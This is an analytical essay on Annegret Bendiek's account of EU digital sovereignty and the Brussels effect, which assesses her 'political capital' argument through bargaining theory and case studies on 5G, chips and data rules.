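# Annegret Bendiek on EU Digital Sovereignty and the Brussels Effect

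## What does Bendiek mean by digital sovereignty, and what is the Brussels effect?

Annegret Bendiek is a German political scientist who writes about European foreign policy, cybersecurity and the regulation of the digital economy. She works in Berlin at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, SWP), a think tank that advises the German parliament and government. She joined SWP in 2005 and was deputy head of its EU/Europe research division from 2020 to 2023, according to her staff profile, *PD Dr. habil. Annegret Bendiek*. *The EU's New Arctic Strategy* (Bendiek and Holste, 2026) lists her current post as Senior Fellow in the same division.

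The EU has some 450 million consumers but very few large internet companies, so Europeans depend heavily on American software and Asian hardware. This dependence has long been a worry in European politics. Bendiek and Stuerzer (2023) note in *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital* that French policy-makers were warning as early as 2013 that Europe could become a "digital colony" of the United States. "Digital sovereignty" has since become the usual term for what would prevent this. Bendiek uses it mainly to mean the ability to agree on rules at home and put them into effect abroad, whereas many people use it to mean having European chips, clouds and companies. She treats this ability as a kind of sovereignty because of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to firms and governments outside the EU.

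### How EU rules travel

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect". *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the EU spreads its standards to foreign markets without going through international institutions or asking other governments to cooperate. The EU writes a rule for its own market. Foreign companies that want to sell there comply, and many then find it simpler to follow the same rule everywhere.

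The usual example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations may do with personal data. It also covers foreign companies that process the data of customers in Europe. Bradford (2021) told her interviewers in *The European Union in a globalised world* that only the EU currently meets all five conditions of her theory.

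Three of the conditions concern the jurisdiction that makes the rules. It needs a consumer market so large and rich that global companies cannot give it up. A March 2022 SWP Comment, a short policy paper by Bendiek and Isabella Stürzer (spelled Stuerzer in the journal article), uses Meta as an example. Its executives threatened to pull Facebook and Instagram out of Europe after a court ruling on data transfers, then backed down, with a quarter of the company's revenue at stake. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules. Under the GDPR, for example, authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Finally, it needs the will to be strict. The United States has had a comparable market and capable agencies for decades, but according to Bradford it lost the will to regulate around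 1990. Strictness matters because a company that meets the toughest standard will usually satisfy looser ones too, but not vice versa.

The remaining conditions explain why the effect appears in some fields and not in others. The target of regulation must be unable to move away. Capital can move to another financial centre to avoid burdensome rules, but consumers stay where they are, so a company gains nothing under the GDPR by relocating its headquarters. Finally, the product or service must be what Bradford calls non-divisible, meaning that running separate versions for separate markets costs more than applying the strict standard to all of them. The obstacle may be legal (a global merger cannot go through in one country and fail in another), technical, or economic, through lost economies of scale. Some firms could split their products but choose not to because they want one brand with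 one reputation. Bradford treats the GDPR as a case of technical non-divisibility because its principle of "privacy by design" pushes engineers to build protection into the product itself.

The evidence on how indivisible data services are is mixed. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites cut their connections to outside web technology providers after the GDPR took effect. Sites that cater to audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR does not bind, did so too, as Bradford would expect. But most US online services give European users more protection than American users, so keeping two sets of privacy rules is apparently cheaper than Bradford assumes.

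Bradford calls this effect on companies the *de facto* Brussels effect. The *de jure* Brussels effect occurs when foreign legislatures adopt EU-style laws. The first can lead to the second through lobbying, because a company that already bears the cost of EU rules wants its domestic competitors to bear it too. Governments also copy EU law because it is detailed and available in many languages, and because the EU offers technical help to those that adopt it. Bradford says this process involves no coercion. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critique from a US technology think tank, disputes this and argues that the EU has often compelled other countries to adopt its rules without giving them a real say.

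The distinction matters for Bendiek's argument because she wants to show influence over governments as well as firms. The SWP Comment counts the American debate on a federal privacy law as a case of the Brussels effect reaching beyond private companies, because Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had jointly called for a law similar to the GDPR. Their call is good evidence that firms lobby for EU-style rules, but weak evidence for a *de jure* effect, which would require Congress to pass a law.

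Bendiek constantly refers to three newer laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content, advertising and transparency, with heavier duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from favouring their own services or shutting out competitors. The AI Act sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. It prohibits a few, such as social scoring by the state, and sets stricter requirements for others as the risk increases.

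### From exporting data protection to "re-sovereignisation"

Bendiek came to sovereignty through data protection. In *Externalizing Europe*, Bendiek and Römer (2019) asked how the EU extends its privacy rules to other states, particularly the US. They called this the "California effect", a term the political scientist David Vogel had introduced to describe how other American states raised their environmental standards to match California's. They identified the marketplace principle, under which the customer's location determines which law applies, as the EU's legal means of extending its rules.

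Bendiek and Magnus Römer also noted that the EU had criticised the United States for applying American law outside American territory, and with the GDPR it was now doing much the same. They did not consider this illegitimate, but they warned that other major economies would probably become less reluctant to pass laws with extraterritorial reach. This warning is hard to reconcile with the more confident tone of Bendiek's later papers. Bradford's prediction that the stricter rule prevails works when two rules differ only in strictness. If one government orders a company to hand over data and another forbids it, there is no stricter rule to converge on, and the EU's precedent makes such conflicts more likely. *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR*, published two years later in *Internet Policy Review* (2021), is more critical. It concludes that the EU's approach is based on power, does little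 to promote European values in a lasting way, and raises false hopes that individual rights are universal.

In February 2021, the European affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a Franco-German expert discussion on the drafts of the DSA and DMA. Bendiek (2021) set out her theory of sovereignty in her written statement for that meeting, *The Impact of the Digital Service Act (DSA) and Digital Markets Act*. She set aside three familiar meanings of the word: the will of the people, the legal authority to make rules, and ultimate power in the jurist Carl Schmitt's sense. In Europe today, she wrote, sovereignty is "more appropriately understood as a multi-level political practice".

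Bendiek calls sovereignty a process rather than a status. Roughly, the process begins when companies, consumer groups, ministries and parliaments argue in public over a proposed rule, as they did in the Commission's consultation on the DSA between June and September 2020. The Commission and the Council of Ministers then broker a common position, which gains legitimacy from the openness of the argument, and the EU defends it in international bodies. In Bendiek's sense, whoever can do this well enough to sustain the European model of society is sovereign. Legal sovereignty belongs to states, and the EU is not one, but sovereignty as a process comes in degrees, so the EU can acquire more of it. Bendiek calls this "re-sovereignisation" and listed five large digital policy projects under that heading, counting the DSA and DMA as one of them.

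Bendiek used a distinction from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf to explain what the two laws would do inside the EU. Negative integration removes barriers to trade between member states, while positive integration uses common powers to correct market failures. The DSA does both. Platforms faced national rules that differed and sometimes contradicted each other, including a German law on illegal online content, so a single EU regulation removes barriers. The DSA also obliges platforms to act on illegal content and to give users a way to complain, which is positive integration. Her argument relies mostly on the positive part. Removing barriers alone gives a bigger market to the companies that already dominate it, in this case American platforms.

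Re-sovereignisation also moves power from national capitals to Brussels. Bendiek told German parliamentarians that the draft DSA would make Brussels a supervisor of political speech in the member states, and that the Commission might in practice displace Germany's Federal Cartel Office. She thought the shift was worthwhile because no national government could manage the task. A reader who values national self-government could accept her whole description and still consider the result a loss.

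A year later, in their March 2022 SWP Comment, Bendiek and Stürzer joined the two lines of work. They adopted Bradford's term and described sovereignty as having an internal and an external side. Internally, the EU guides its members through cross-border problems, such as platform liability, and so draws them closer together. Externally, it writes its norms into the conditions for entering its market. Bendiek and Stürzer urged the EU to use this leverage in the Trade and Technology Council, an EU-US forum that had first met in September 2021.

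Some of the Comment's claims go further than the facts support. It treats the DSA and DMA as already in place, although the European Parliament did not approve them until July 2022. Its leading example of the Brussels effect is a 2021 code of conduct on data protection for cloud providers, which Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud had adopted. Bendiek and Stürzer say that the code is not legally binding, but also that only companies which comply with it may operate cloud services in the EU. These statements contradict each other. If the code is voluntary, the example shows that large firms are willing to adopt European standards, but not that they had to.

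The January 2023 article in the journal *Digital Society* gave the missing explanation of how the two sides connect. Bendiek and Stuerzer argue that a rule that has survived negotiation among 27 states carries "political capital" abroad, and that the prospect of using it abroad helps the 27 to agree. They present this internal dimension as previously overlooked, though Bradford had already noted in 2021 that the effect was proving useful for European integration. In a chapter of SWP's *Geoeconomic Zeitenwende* (2026), Bendiek and Tobias Scholz again describe an internal side (integrated digital markets and citizens' rights) and an external side (global standard-setting), and say that the two reinforce each other.

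### Other definitions, and what a rule-centred one leaves out

In 2020 the European Parliament's research service defined digital sovereignty as "Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world". Bendiek and Stuerzer quote this definition without objecting to it, but their own leads to different conclusions in practice. If every European ministry stored its files with American cloud companies that obeyed EU law, and the EU had a common position on cloud standards, Bendiek could call that sovereignty. Under the research service's definition, that is doubtful, since the EU could not act for long without the Americans. A Europe with its own clouds and chip factories, but whose governments could agree on nothing, would be fairly independent but not very sovereign by Bendiek's standard. The definitions overlap at one point, because the research service also worried about whether European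 rule-makers could enforce their laws against foreign technology companies.

Official use of the term "digital sovereignty" has moved towards independence. Teevan, Pearson and Muscat (2026), in *Sovereignty in European international digital policy*, find that the EU still has no single definition, but its policymakers increasingly agree on the aims of reducing critical dependencies at every layer of digital technology and making European industry more competitive. Lucenti (2026), in *Having Your Digital Cake and Eating It*, contrasts an EU narrative of open "digital connectivity" with a more recent and defensive one of "digital sovereignty", which stresses EU-based industry, diversified supply chains and less reliance on outside powers. Bendiek instead emphasises procedure, which is not part of either aim that Teevan, Pearson and Muscat identify.

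A rule-centred definition most obviously leaves out supply. Rules can influence a company that wants to keep selling, but they don't help if its own government orders it to stop or a factory in Taiwan closes. The definition can also leave out market structure. Batikas and colleagues found that concentration in web technology services increased after the GDPR came in, so a law can influence other countries and still leave Europeans dealing with fewer suppliers. And if sovereignty is a process, it is hard to say what would count as failure. When disputes held up the EU's law on semiconductors, Bendiek and Stuerzer took the delay as a sign that consensual decision-making was "very much intact". They may be right, but if both agreement and disagreement count as success, the concept needs a further test, such as whether anything was built.

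Bendiek has never claimed that rules can substitute for industry. "New rules for the network are one thing. Creating European competitors is another," Bendiek told the Bundestag, noting that SAP, the German software company, was the only European group as large as the firms targeted by the draft rules. The SWP Comment concedes that Europe lacks production capacity, big digital companies and some of the necessary infrastructure. Bendiek and Stuerzer write that the leverage the EU gains from the DSA and DMA "does not fill the big technological gap". They argue that sovereignty must not mean self-sufficiency and that the EU can get what it lacks through partnerships with friendly democracies, above all the United States. This is reasonable as long as those countries remain friendly, but it makes the EU's digital sovereignty depend on their goodwill, which the EU does not control.

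Her recent work pays more attention to physical infrastructure. Bendiek and Holste tie Europe's digital sovereignty to submarine cables in the Arctic. About 97 per cent of intercontinental data traffic runs through some 500 cables, and 90 per cent of the traffic between Europe and Asia passes through a single strait at the mouth of the Red Sea. They want the EU to help pay for northern routes, which they estimate would cost around 4.3 billion euros. The big American technology companies have so far shown no interest in investing in these routes. EU policy abroad has broadened in a similar way. In *Charting the EU's global digital engagement*, Bômont and von der Brelie (2026) counted 199 EU-led digital initiatives around the world and found that they now go well beyond regulation to include infrastructure, research and cybersecurity.

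## How are regulatory power and political capital supposed to reinforce each other?

In their 2023 article, Bendiek and Stuerzer describe a loop between agreement inside the EU and influence outside it. It runs roughly like this:

1. Member states with different interests bargain over a proposed rule, along with the EU institutions, companies and other outside groups, until they reach a compromise.
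2. The compromise took so much work that nobody wants to reopen it. Foreign governments and companies can therefore expect the rule to last.
3. The Commission takes the rule into talks abroad, such as those of the Trade and Technology Council, and can credibly say that it speaks for all 27 members.
4. Foreign firms and governments adapt to the rule. Members see that agreeing has given them influence, and the Commission can point to this when it asks for the next compromise.

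Bendiek and Stuerzer never exactly define the political capital that such a compromise gives the EU abroad, and they use the term in two senses. Sometimes it means rigidity, because a rule agreed among 27 states is hard to undo in a negotiation, which helps a negotiator refuse concessions. Elsewhere it means reliability, because the rule shows what the EU wants and will stick to, which gives companies reason to believe that money spent on compliance will not be wasted.

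EU members may compromise simply because they expect influence abroad to follow, so the loop can start without an earlier success there. This makes the argument easier to believe but harder to test, since expectations are less well documented than votes or laws.

Bendiek and Stuerzer acknowledge that Bradford had looked at motives inside the EU, such as competition between European firms and the wish of some members to spread their preferences to others. In their view, she left out the bargaining power that the work of reaching agreement creates. But in Bradford's theory, companies comply with EU rules without any bargaining. A phone maker that wants to keep selling in Europe cares how long 27 governments argued only as a clue to how long the rule will last. Political capital should therefore matter mostly when governments negotiate with each other, which Bradford's theory does not try to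 explain.

### Tying one's own hands

The theory behind this goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The man makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller knows about the bet, he can sell to the man for $16,000 or not at all.

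Schelling applied the same reasoning to trade talks. If the US executive is free to accept any deal, its partners will expect it to give way. But if legislation limits what it may accept, and Congress will not meet in time to change the law, they have to treat the limit as fixed. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. Schelling also warned that the other side must be able to see the commitment and may be able to make one too, and that two incompatible commitments produce a stalemate.

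Putnam (1988) developed the idea into the "two-level game", in which a negotiator bargains with foreigners at one table and with domestic groups at another. Each side has a "win-set", the deals it prefers to no deal, and an agreement has to fall within both. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) point out in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* that the EU has an extra table. Governments answer to interests at home, then bargain with each other in the Council before the Commission bargains abroad.

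This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning of Clark and colleagues, who assume that the two sides settle near the middle of the range both can accept. Suppose the EU and the US are negotiating a common standard for platforms, with strictness measured from 0 to 100. The US will accept anything up to 70. The Commission, left to itself, would accept 30 or more.

| Lowest strictness the EU can accept | Range of possible deals | Midpoint |
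|---|---|---|
| 30 (the Commission alone) | 30 to 70 | 50 |
| 60 (floor fixed by the members) | 60 to 70 | 65 |
| 80 (higher floor fixed by the members) | none | no deal |
| 40 (floor of 60, lowered by a tariff threat) | 40 to 70 | 55 |

The members' floor of 60 moves the expected result from 50 to 65, although neither the Commission nor the Americans have changed their minds. A floor of 80 makes a deal impossible. The Americans can use the same tactic. If Congress would reject anything above 55, a European floor of 60 also makes a deal impossible.

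The last row shows how a tariff threat works. The floor is the point below which members would rather have no deal. If Washington threatens tariffs on European cars should the talks fail, having no deal becomes worse for members, and they may settle for 40. Schelling saw this weakness in his house example, where the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. His remedy was for the buyer to bet with many people, because bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. Having 27 governments gives the EU some protection of this kind. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, describe the American pressure on EU technology rules since 2025, which tests that protection.

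### How well tied hands work

Bendiek and Stuerzer draw on this tradition when they write that EU rules project "the power of sunk negotiation costs" onto the EU's partners. The phrase is slightly inaccurate, because a rational negotiator ignores sunk costs, which have already been incurred and cannot be recovered. The Commission is constrained by the difficulty it would face in reopening the bargain. For example, one member state may have accepted a strict clause on advertising in exchange for lighter duties on small firms. If the Commission trades away the lighter duties, that state will want something else in their place.

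For this point Bendiek and Stuerzer cite a 2011 article by Dluhosch and Ziegler, who simulated trade talks in which a domestic opposition or institution could veto the result. The threat of a veto "frequently but not always" got the negotiator a better outcome, depending on what they call a "bully effect" and a "serenity effect". Roughly, the bully effect is the pressure that the threat puts on the other side. The serenity effect resembles patience in standard bargaining models, where the side that minds delay or failure less can hold out for more. A veto therefore helps little against a partner who doesn't much mind if the talks fail. In the example above, such a partner would have an upper limit well below 70.

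In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys also attaches conditions to the conjecture, noting that a small win-set can rule out good deals as well as bad ones. His model supports the conjecture in a wide range of cases where the existing situation is harmful, with exceptions when negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. He finds that negotiators benefit from unity at home on issues where the two sides agree, and from division at home on those where they disagree. Bendiek and Stuerzer mostly emphasize the benefits of unity, so they may underestimate how much Europe's internal disagreements can help it negotiate.

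Clark and colleagues tested the conjecture on the EU-US farm talks of 1986 to 1993, which were part of the Uruguay Round of world trade negotiations. In 1987 the United States proposed abolishing all farm subsidies by 2000. France and other members insisted on keeping the existing system, and the Europeans could agree only on a position that Washington would not accept. A meeting in December 1990 that was meant to conclude the round ended without a deal.

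In May 1992 the Europeans reformed their farm policy, which gave the Commission's negotiators more room. The US threatened a trade war that autumn, and in November the two sides reached the Blair House agreement, which included a 21 per cent cut in the volume of subsidised exports. France denounced it. In September 1993 the twelve governments demanded "clarification" and regained closer control of the talks. The Americans gave ground, and the final deal was better for European farmers than the Blair House agreement.

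So the EU's negotiators got no deal when they had little room to compromise, got one when they had more, and got better terms after France restricted them again. This fits the conjecture well, including the danger of stalemate. But the Americans also faced a deadline, because on 15 December 1993 the administration would lose its "fast-track" authority, under which Congress votes on a trade agreement without amending it. The deadline probably made the French threat more effective, though we can't tell from a single case by how much.

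Clark and colleagues also report statistical work by Duchesne on 75 disputes in which the US used Section 301, a trade law aimed at unfair foreign practices. American negotiators did worse against governments that faced many institutional constraints at home. They also did worse against the EU than against Japan, where a majority government faces no institutional veto. But among the main targets, only the EU could endure an interruption of trade about as well as the US, so its size may explain part of its success.

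*What Single Voice?*, by Meunier, draws a distinction that is a bigger problem for Bendiek's argument. When a foreign partner wants the EU to change its own policy, as in the farm talks, giving each member a veto makes the EU a tough bargainer, since the partner can get no more than the most reluctant member will concede. When the EU wants the partner to change, its internal rules matter less. By this reasoning, national vetoes help the Commission resist American demands to soften the Digital Markets Act, but do much less to persuade Congress to pass a privacy law. Bendiek and Stuerzer claim that political capital helps with the harder task of motivating other states to adopt European rules.

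The best way to defend the claim is to combine it with Bradford's. If the Commission uses political capital to keep a rule intact under foreign pressure, companies that find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere will spread the rule abroad. This argument is narrower than the article's but better supported.

Bendiek and Stuerzer count the EU's long public debates as an advantage, because they make its positions legitimate and credible. But Meunier recounts that Hugo Paemen, the EU's chief negotiator in the Uruguay Round, complained that members give away the EU's bottom line by revealing their positions in Council meetings. Both views make sense in Schelling's terms, because openness makes a real limit believable but also makes it much harder to bluff about a false one.

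### From influence abroad to agreement at home

The Schelling conjecture covers only the half of the loop that runs from domestic constraints to foreign results. Putnam offers a parallel for the other half. In 1978, officials in West Germany's Chancellor's Office and Economics Ministry wanted to stimulate the economy but had little hope of overcoming the Finance Ministry and the Free Democrats, a party in the governing coalition. Foreign pressure for a stimulus helped them win the argument at home, and West Germany agreed to one at a summit in Bonn that year.

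The Commission would do something similar if it told hesitant governments that they must agree on platform rules before Washington or Beijing set the terms. Pro-Europeans have long made this sort of appeal. Meunier quotes a French advertisement from the 1992 Maastricht Treaty referendum: "Let's unite. And the world will listen to us."

Neither example shows that a government gave up something it wanted in a digital law to gain influence abroad, which the loop requires. A government may have compromised to remove barriers in the single market, to protect users, or because it was going to lose the vote anyway. Bendiek and Stuerzer infer the motive from the situation rather than from interviews or negotiating records, which is the weakest part of their evidence.

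The two halves of the loop can also work against each other. The Commission has more leverage abroad when member states are hard to satisfy. If the prospect of influence makes them more willing to compromise, foreign governments may also find them easier to satisfy. The loop works best if member states compromise while negotiating a rule but resist changing it once it is law. That is plausible, since changing an EU law takes a new proposal from the Commission and new majorities in the Council and Parliament.

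### The comparison with California and Beijing

Bendiek and Stuerzer try to show that consensus matters by comparing the EU with two other exporters of rules. They argue that the California effect, which Vogel described in 1995, comes from the size of the state's market alone. Since 2011 the Democrats have held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, so California can pass laws without reconciling positions nearly as varied as those of the EU's 27 countries.

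Vogel described the effect 16 years before that period of one-party control began, which is a problem for this contrast. If California spread its standards without a laborious consensus, a large market can be enough. Bendiek and Stuerzer could reply that they never called political capital necessary, only an additional source of power for the EU. That is fair, but then the comparison shows only that the EU makes laws differently, not that this gives it more influence.

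Erie and Streinz introduced the term "Beijing effect" in 2021 for China's growing influence on data governance abroad. China supplies digital infrastructure to developing countries, which adopt some of its norms along with the equipment. Bendiek and Stuerzer argue that China's influence depends on weaker partners who need its technology, while the EU can influence economies as strong as the American one. They add that Chinese laws emerge from a closed process and can change quickly, so partners cannot rely on them as they can on EU laws.

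The point about reliability has some merit, since China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to cooperate with the authorities, has made several governments wary of Chinese suppliers. The contrast between European credibility and dependence on China is less clear. Bendiek and Stuerzer write that developing countries often welcome Chinese help at first, but elsewhere that they are "coerced" into adopting Chinese standards. The EU also uses dependence, for instance when it makes membership or easy data transfers conditional on compatible laws.

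California, China and the EU differ in too many ways for a comparison among them to isolate the effect of consensus. A better test, which Bendiek and Stuerzer do not attempt, would compare laws within the EU. If political capital works as they suppose, laws that nearly every member state supported should fare better abroad than laws that passed over strong opposition, after allowing for differences in subject and market size.

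### Majority votes and comitology

The article repeatedly describes EU law-making as based on consensus, but most EU digital laws, including the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA, need only a qualified majority in the Council, currently 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. One government therefore cannot impose a floor of 60 if enough of the others would accept 45. France's role in the farm talks depended on a veto, which no single government has over most digital legislation.

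In practice, governments seldom force a contested vote. Haege (2013) observed that the Council still usually decided unanimously, although qualified majority rule had long applied in most major policy areas. According to Meunier, only 14 per cent of the legislation that the Council adopted in 1994 went to a formal vote with votes against or abstentions. But a habit of consensus constrains the Council less than a veto does, because each government knows that the others could outvote it.

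A better reply is that a finished law binds the Commission regardless of the vote. The Commission cannot promise Washington an exemption that the text of the DSA does not allow, which is very close to Schelling's example of an executive bound by legislation. How firmly it is bound depends on how readily the EU amends its laws. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to existing digital rules, parts of which are now in force. *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, published by ECDPM, a think tank on Europe's external relations, interprets the package as a sign that the current regulatory approach may be nearing its end. A foreign negotiator could reasonably conclude that European compromises are less final than Bendiek and Stuerzer suppose.

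They also use the wrong name for the process. In their article, they credit "the EU comitology procedure" with reconciling the needs of all member states, and in their earlier SWP Comment, *Advancing European Internal and External Digital Sovereignty* (2022), they also attribute exported EU rules to it. Comitology refers to the committees of national representatives through which member states control the Commission when it uses its implementing powers, usually to settle details after a law has passed. The Parliament and the Council adopted the GDPR together under the ordinary legislative procedure.

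The argument still holds if the word is corrected, since the bargaining that Bendiek and Stuerzer describe is plainly legislative. But the distinction between legislation and implementing decisions affects how much political capital a measure can have behind it. When the Commission decides that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for free transfers, it uses implementing powers under the supervision of such a committee. It also decides which companies count as gatekeepers. It has more freedom over these decisions than over the text of a law, so it has less excuse to refuse when a foreign government asks for a concession.

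### Different problems, different sources of power

In the conference draft *Wrestling referees?*, Young (2022) objects to using the Brussels effect as a general explanation of European influence over digital rules. In his view, it explains a good deal about how companies treat privacy and online content, less about competition cases and very little about digital taxes. Google and Microsoft, for example, responded to some EU competition rulings by changing their conduct only in Europe. The effect also explains little about why a foreign parliament would copy an EU law, since that decision depends heavily on the country's own politics.

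Negotiations between governments depend on still other resources. According to Young, the side with the better alternative to a deal has the advantage. Strict rules improve the EU's alternative if it can keep non-compliant products or services out of its market. If it can't, the rules burden its own firms while foreign competitors carry on as before, and the EU needs the agreement more than its partner does. The EU's bargaining position could therefore vary from field to field even if its political capital stayed the same.

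In technical standard-setting, expertise and votes matter more. Young counted European bodies in eight of the 15 seats on the management board of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical and electronic technology. China and the United States had one each. The EU's influence there comes largely from well-coordinated national standards organisations and owes little to legislative compromises among governments. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the AI Act in *Internet Policy Review*, builds on Young's earlier work in a similar way and distinguishes cases where the EU sets rules for others from cases where it adopts rules set elsewhere.

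Young's examples also provide the best support for Bendiek and Stuerzer's claim that members must agree at home before the EU can achieve much abroad. The EU had no common policy in the OECD's talks on taxing digital companies or in a UN working group on cybersecurity, and Young found that it was struggling to assert itself. These cases don't show how much influence the EU gains once its members agree. Teevan and colleagues wrote in 2026, after years of new digital laws, that turning this legislation into a coherent strategy abroad was still the EU's key challenge in international digital policy.

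## Do the cases of 5G, chips and data transfers support the argument?

Bendiek and Stuerzer support their loop with four case studies: 5G networks, semiconductors, platform regulation and data protection. All four come from the agenda of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), but they give no criterion for choosing these over the council's other business. For each case, they recount EU documents and press coverage and then interpret them in terms of the Brussels effect.

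This method can show that political capital is a plausible explanation, but not how much it explains. The article has no measure of political capital and no comparison cases, such as an EU law that no one abroad followed. Bendiek and Stuerzer still conclude that the cases "confirm the analytical merit" of the Brussels effect and show that its two dimensions reinforce each other. Their standard for confirmation is also low, since a proposal that only provoked complaints from the US government would meet it. In three of the cases, the confirmation they cite is that the EU set or proposed standards for mostly foreign companies and so provided the agenda for transatlantic debate.

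### 5G and Huawei

In January 2020 the Commission presented a "toolbox" for the security of 5G networks. It recommends strict access controls and "necessary exclusions" of high-risk suppliers. The debate was mainly about Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer that by 2021 had signed more 5G contracts than any other company, half of them for networks in Europe. The toolbox is not binding, and the certification scheme in the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act is voluntary too.

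Bendiek and Stuerzer argue that agreeing on these standards made the EU more credible, even though some members applied them only in part. They write that by showing it was willing to fine Huawei and turn down investment, the EU created political capital that "can encourage investments from the US instead". Their example is the American chipmaker Intel, which had just announced a large investment in Europe.

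The evidence on 5G and chips is thin. The newspaper article cited for the willingness to fine Huawei has a headline about an EU case against China at the World Trade Organization. That case concerned Chinese courts that stopped European patent holders from suing elsewhere, and the WTO cannot fine a company. Intel planned chip factories and research, which don't replace Huawei's antennas and base stations. Two European companies, Ericsson and Nokia, make that equipment.

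They also cite Sweden, which excluded Huawei in 2020, as proof that companies unwilling to meet EU standards lose access to the market. But the Swedish telecoms regulator acted on the advice of the country's own armed forces and security service. Huawei also couldn't have solved the problem by meeting a technical standard, because governments were worried about its ties to the Chinese state. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre certified a Huawei product, then clarified that the certificate covered only the product's technical abilities. The Brussels effect cannot work here because it relies on companies changing what they do to comply with EU rules, and Huawei can't comply with a rule that excludes it for being Chinese.

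American pressure is a good rival explanation for the restrictions European governments did impose. The article reports that Washington threatened to stop sharing intelligence with partners that relied on Huawei, and that American critics found the toolbox too lax. If the threats worked, the restrictions show American influence on Europe. European security agencies had their own worries, so the threats were probably not the only cause.

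National action remained uneven. In June 2023 the Commission reported that only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. A year later Germany agreed with its network operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, but gave them until 2029 to replace the two suppliers' management software elsewhere in the networks.

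The EU still had no binding rules on high-risk suppliers by early December 2026. The Commission proposed them on 20 January 2026 in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. In *The spotlight on suppliers*, Charalambous and Michael (2026) call the revision the natural next step after the toolbox. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the Commission or any three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' parts from key equipment. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, governments want the deadline to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

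The draft would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as sources of cyber risk. Kitson (2026), citing Politico, reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that member states have dropped that power because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban or remove equipment from individual suppliers. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that failing to name high-risk adversaries could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence.

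If the law passes, the EU would move from a toolbox that each government could ignore to a binding duty, which would be a real step in integration. This would support Bendiek's view that the EU gains capacity to act by working through its disagreements, though it would have taken more than six years. But the loop works only if the prospect of influence abroad helps members agree, and in this case fear of a foreign government made them agree on less.

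### Chips and Intel

The European Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022 to bring semiconductor production back to Europe. In March 2022 Intel announced plans to invest up to 80 billion euros in the EU over ten years, including a factory in Germany, a research centre in France and projects in Ireland, Italy, Poland and Spain. Bendiek and Stuerzer read the long European debate over chips as a signal of the EU's interests and its terms for cooperation. They argue that the shared commitment to rebuild capacity "constitutes political capital" and can help attract international investors.

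The article uses Intel's announcement in two of its four cases, as a reward for unity over Huawei and in connection with the chips strategy. The cases therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The article also concedes that the EU lacks the leverage to shape the transatlantic chip supply chain as it would like. The Chips Act is mainly a programme of public support, so it contains little that a foreign company could adopt as a worldwide standard. The Brussels effect in Bradford's sense can hardly be what attracted Intel.

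Subsidies explain the announcement more simply. In April 2021 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, publicly asked for about 8 billion euros in state support to make a European factory competitive with one in Asia. In June 2023 the German government promised nearly 10 billion euros for the plant in Magdeburg. Attracting such an investment also does not require a compromise among 27 governments. Intel announced a large new site in Ohio in January 2022, two months before its European plan, while Congress was debating subsidies for chip factories.

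A defender of the article could rightly reply that subsidies also need credibility, because a factory takes years to build and the company must trust the state to pay. But in this case the German government made the promise, and the EU's part was mostly to permit national aid that its competition rules would otherwise restrict. The article reports that some governments worried about French and German industrial policy. They had reason to, because a system that relies on national money favours the countries with the most to spend.

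Most of the investment never arrived. Intel paused the German project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a planned plant in Poland. It had lost nearly 19 billion dollars in 2024, and its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Intel did open a new factory in Ireland in 2023, but it had been making chips there for decades. European credibility may still have played a part in the original decision, since a company in trouble may abandon a sound plan. But the article loses its main example of political capital bringing in investment. The subsidy explanation also has limits, because 10 billion euros was not enough to keep Intel from cancelling the German plant.

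The Chips Act came into force in September 2023, slightly later than the mid-2023 date given as possible in the article. The EU aims to produce 20 per cent of the world's chips by value by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that the Act was very unlikely to be enough to reach this target. The Commission itself forecast a share of 11.7 per cent. The auditors also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the expected 86 billion euros in funding, with member states and industry providing the rest. Agreement on a common strategy therefore gave the EU little control over the means to carry it out.

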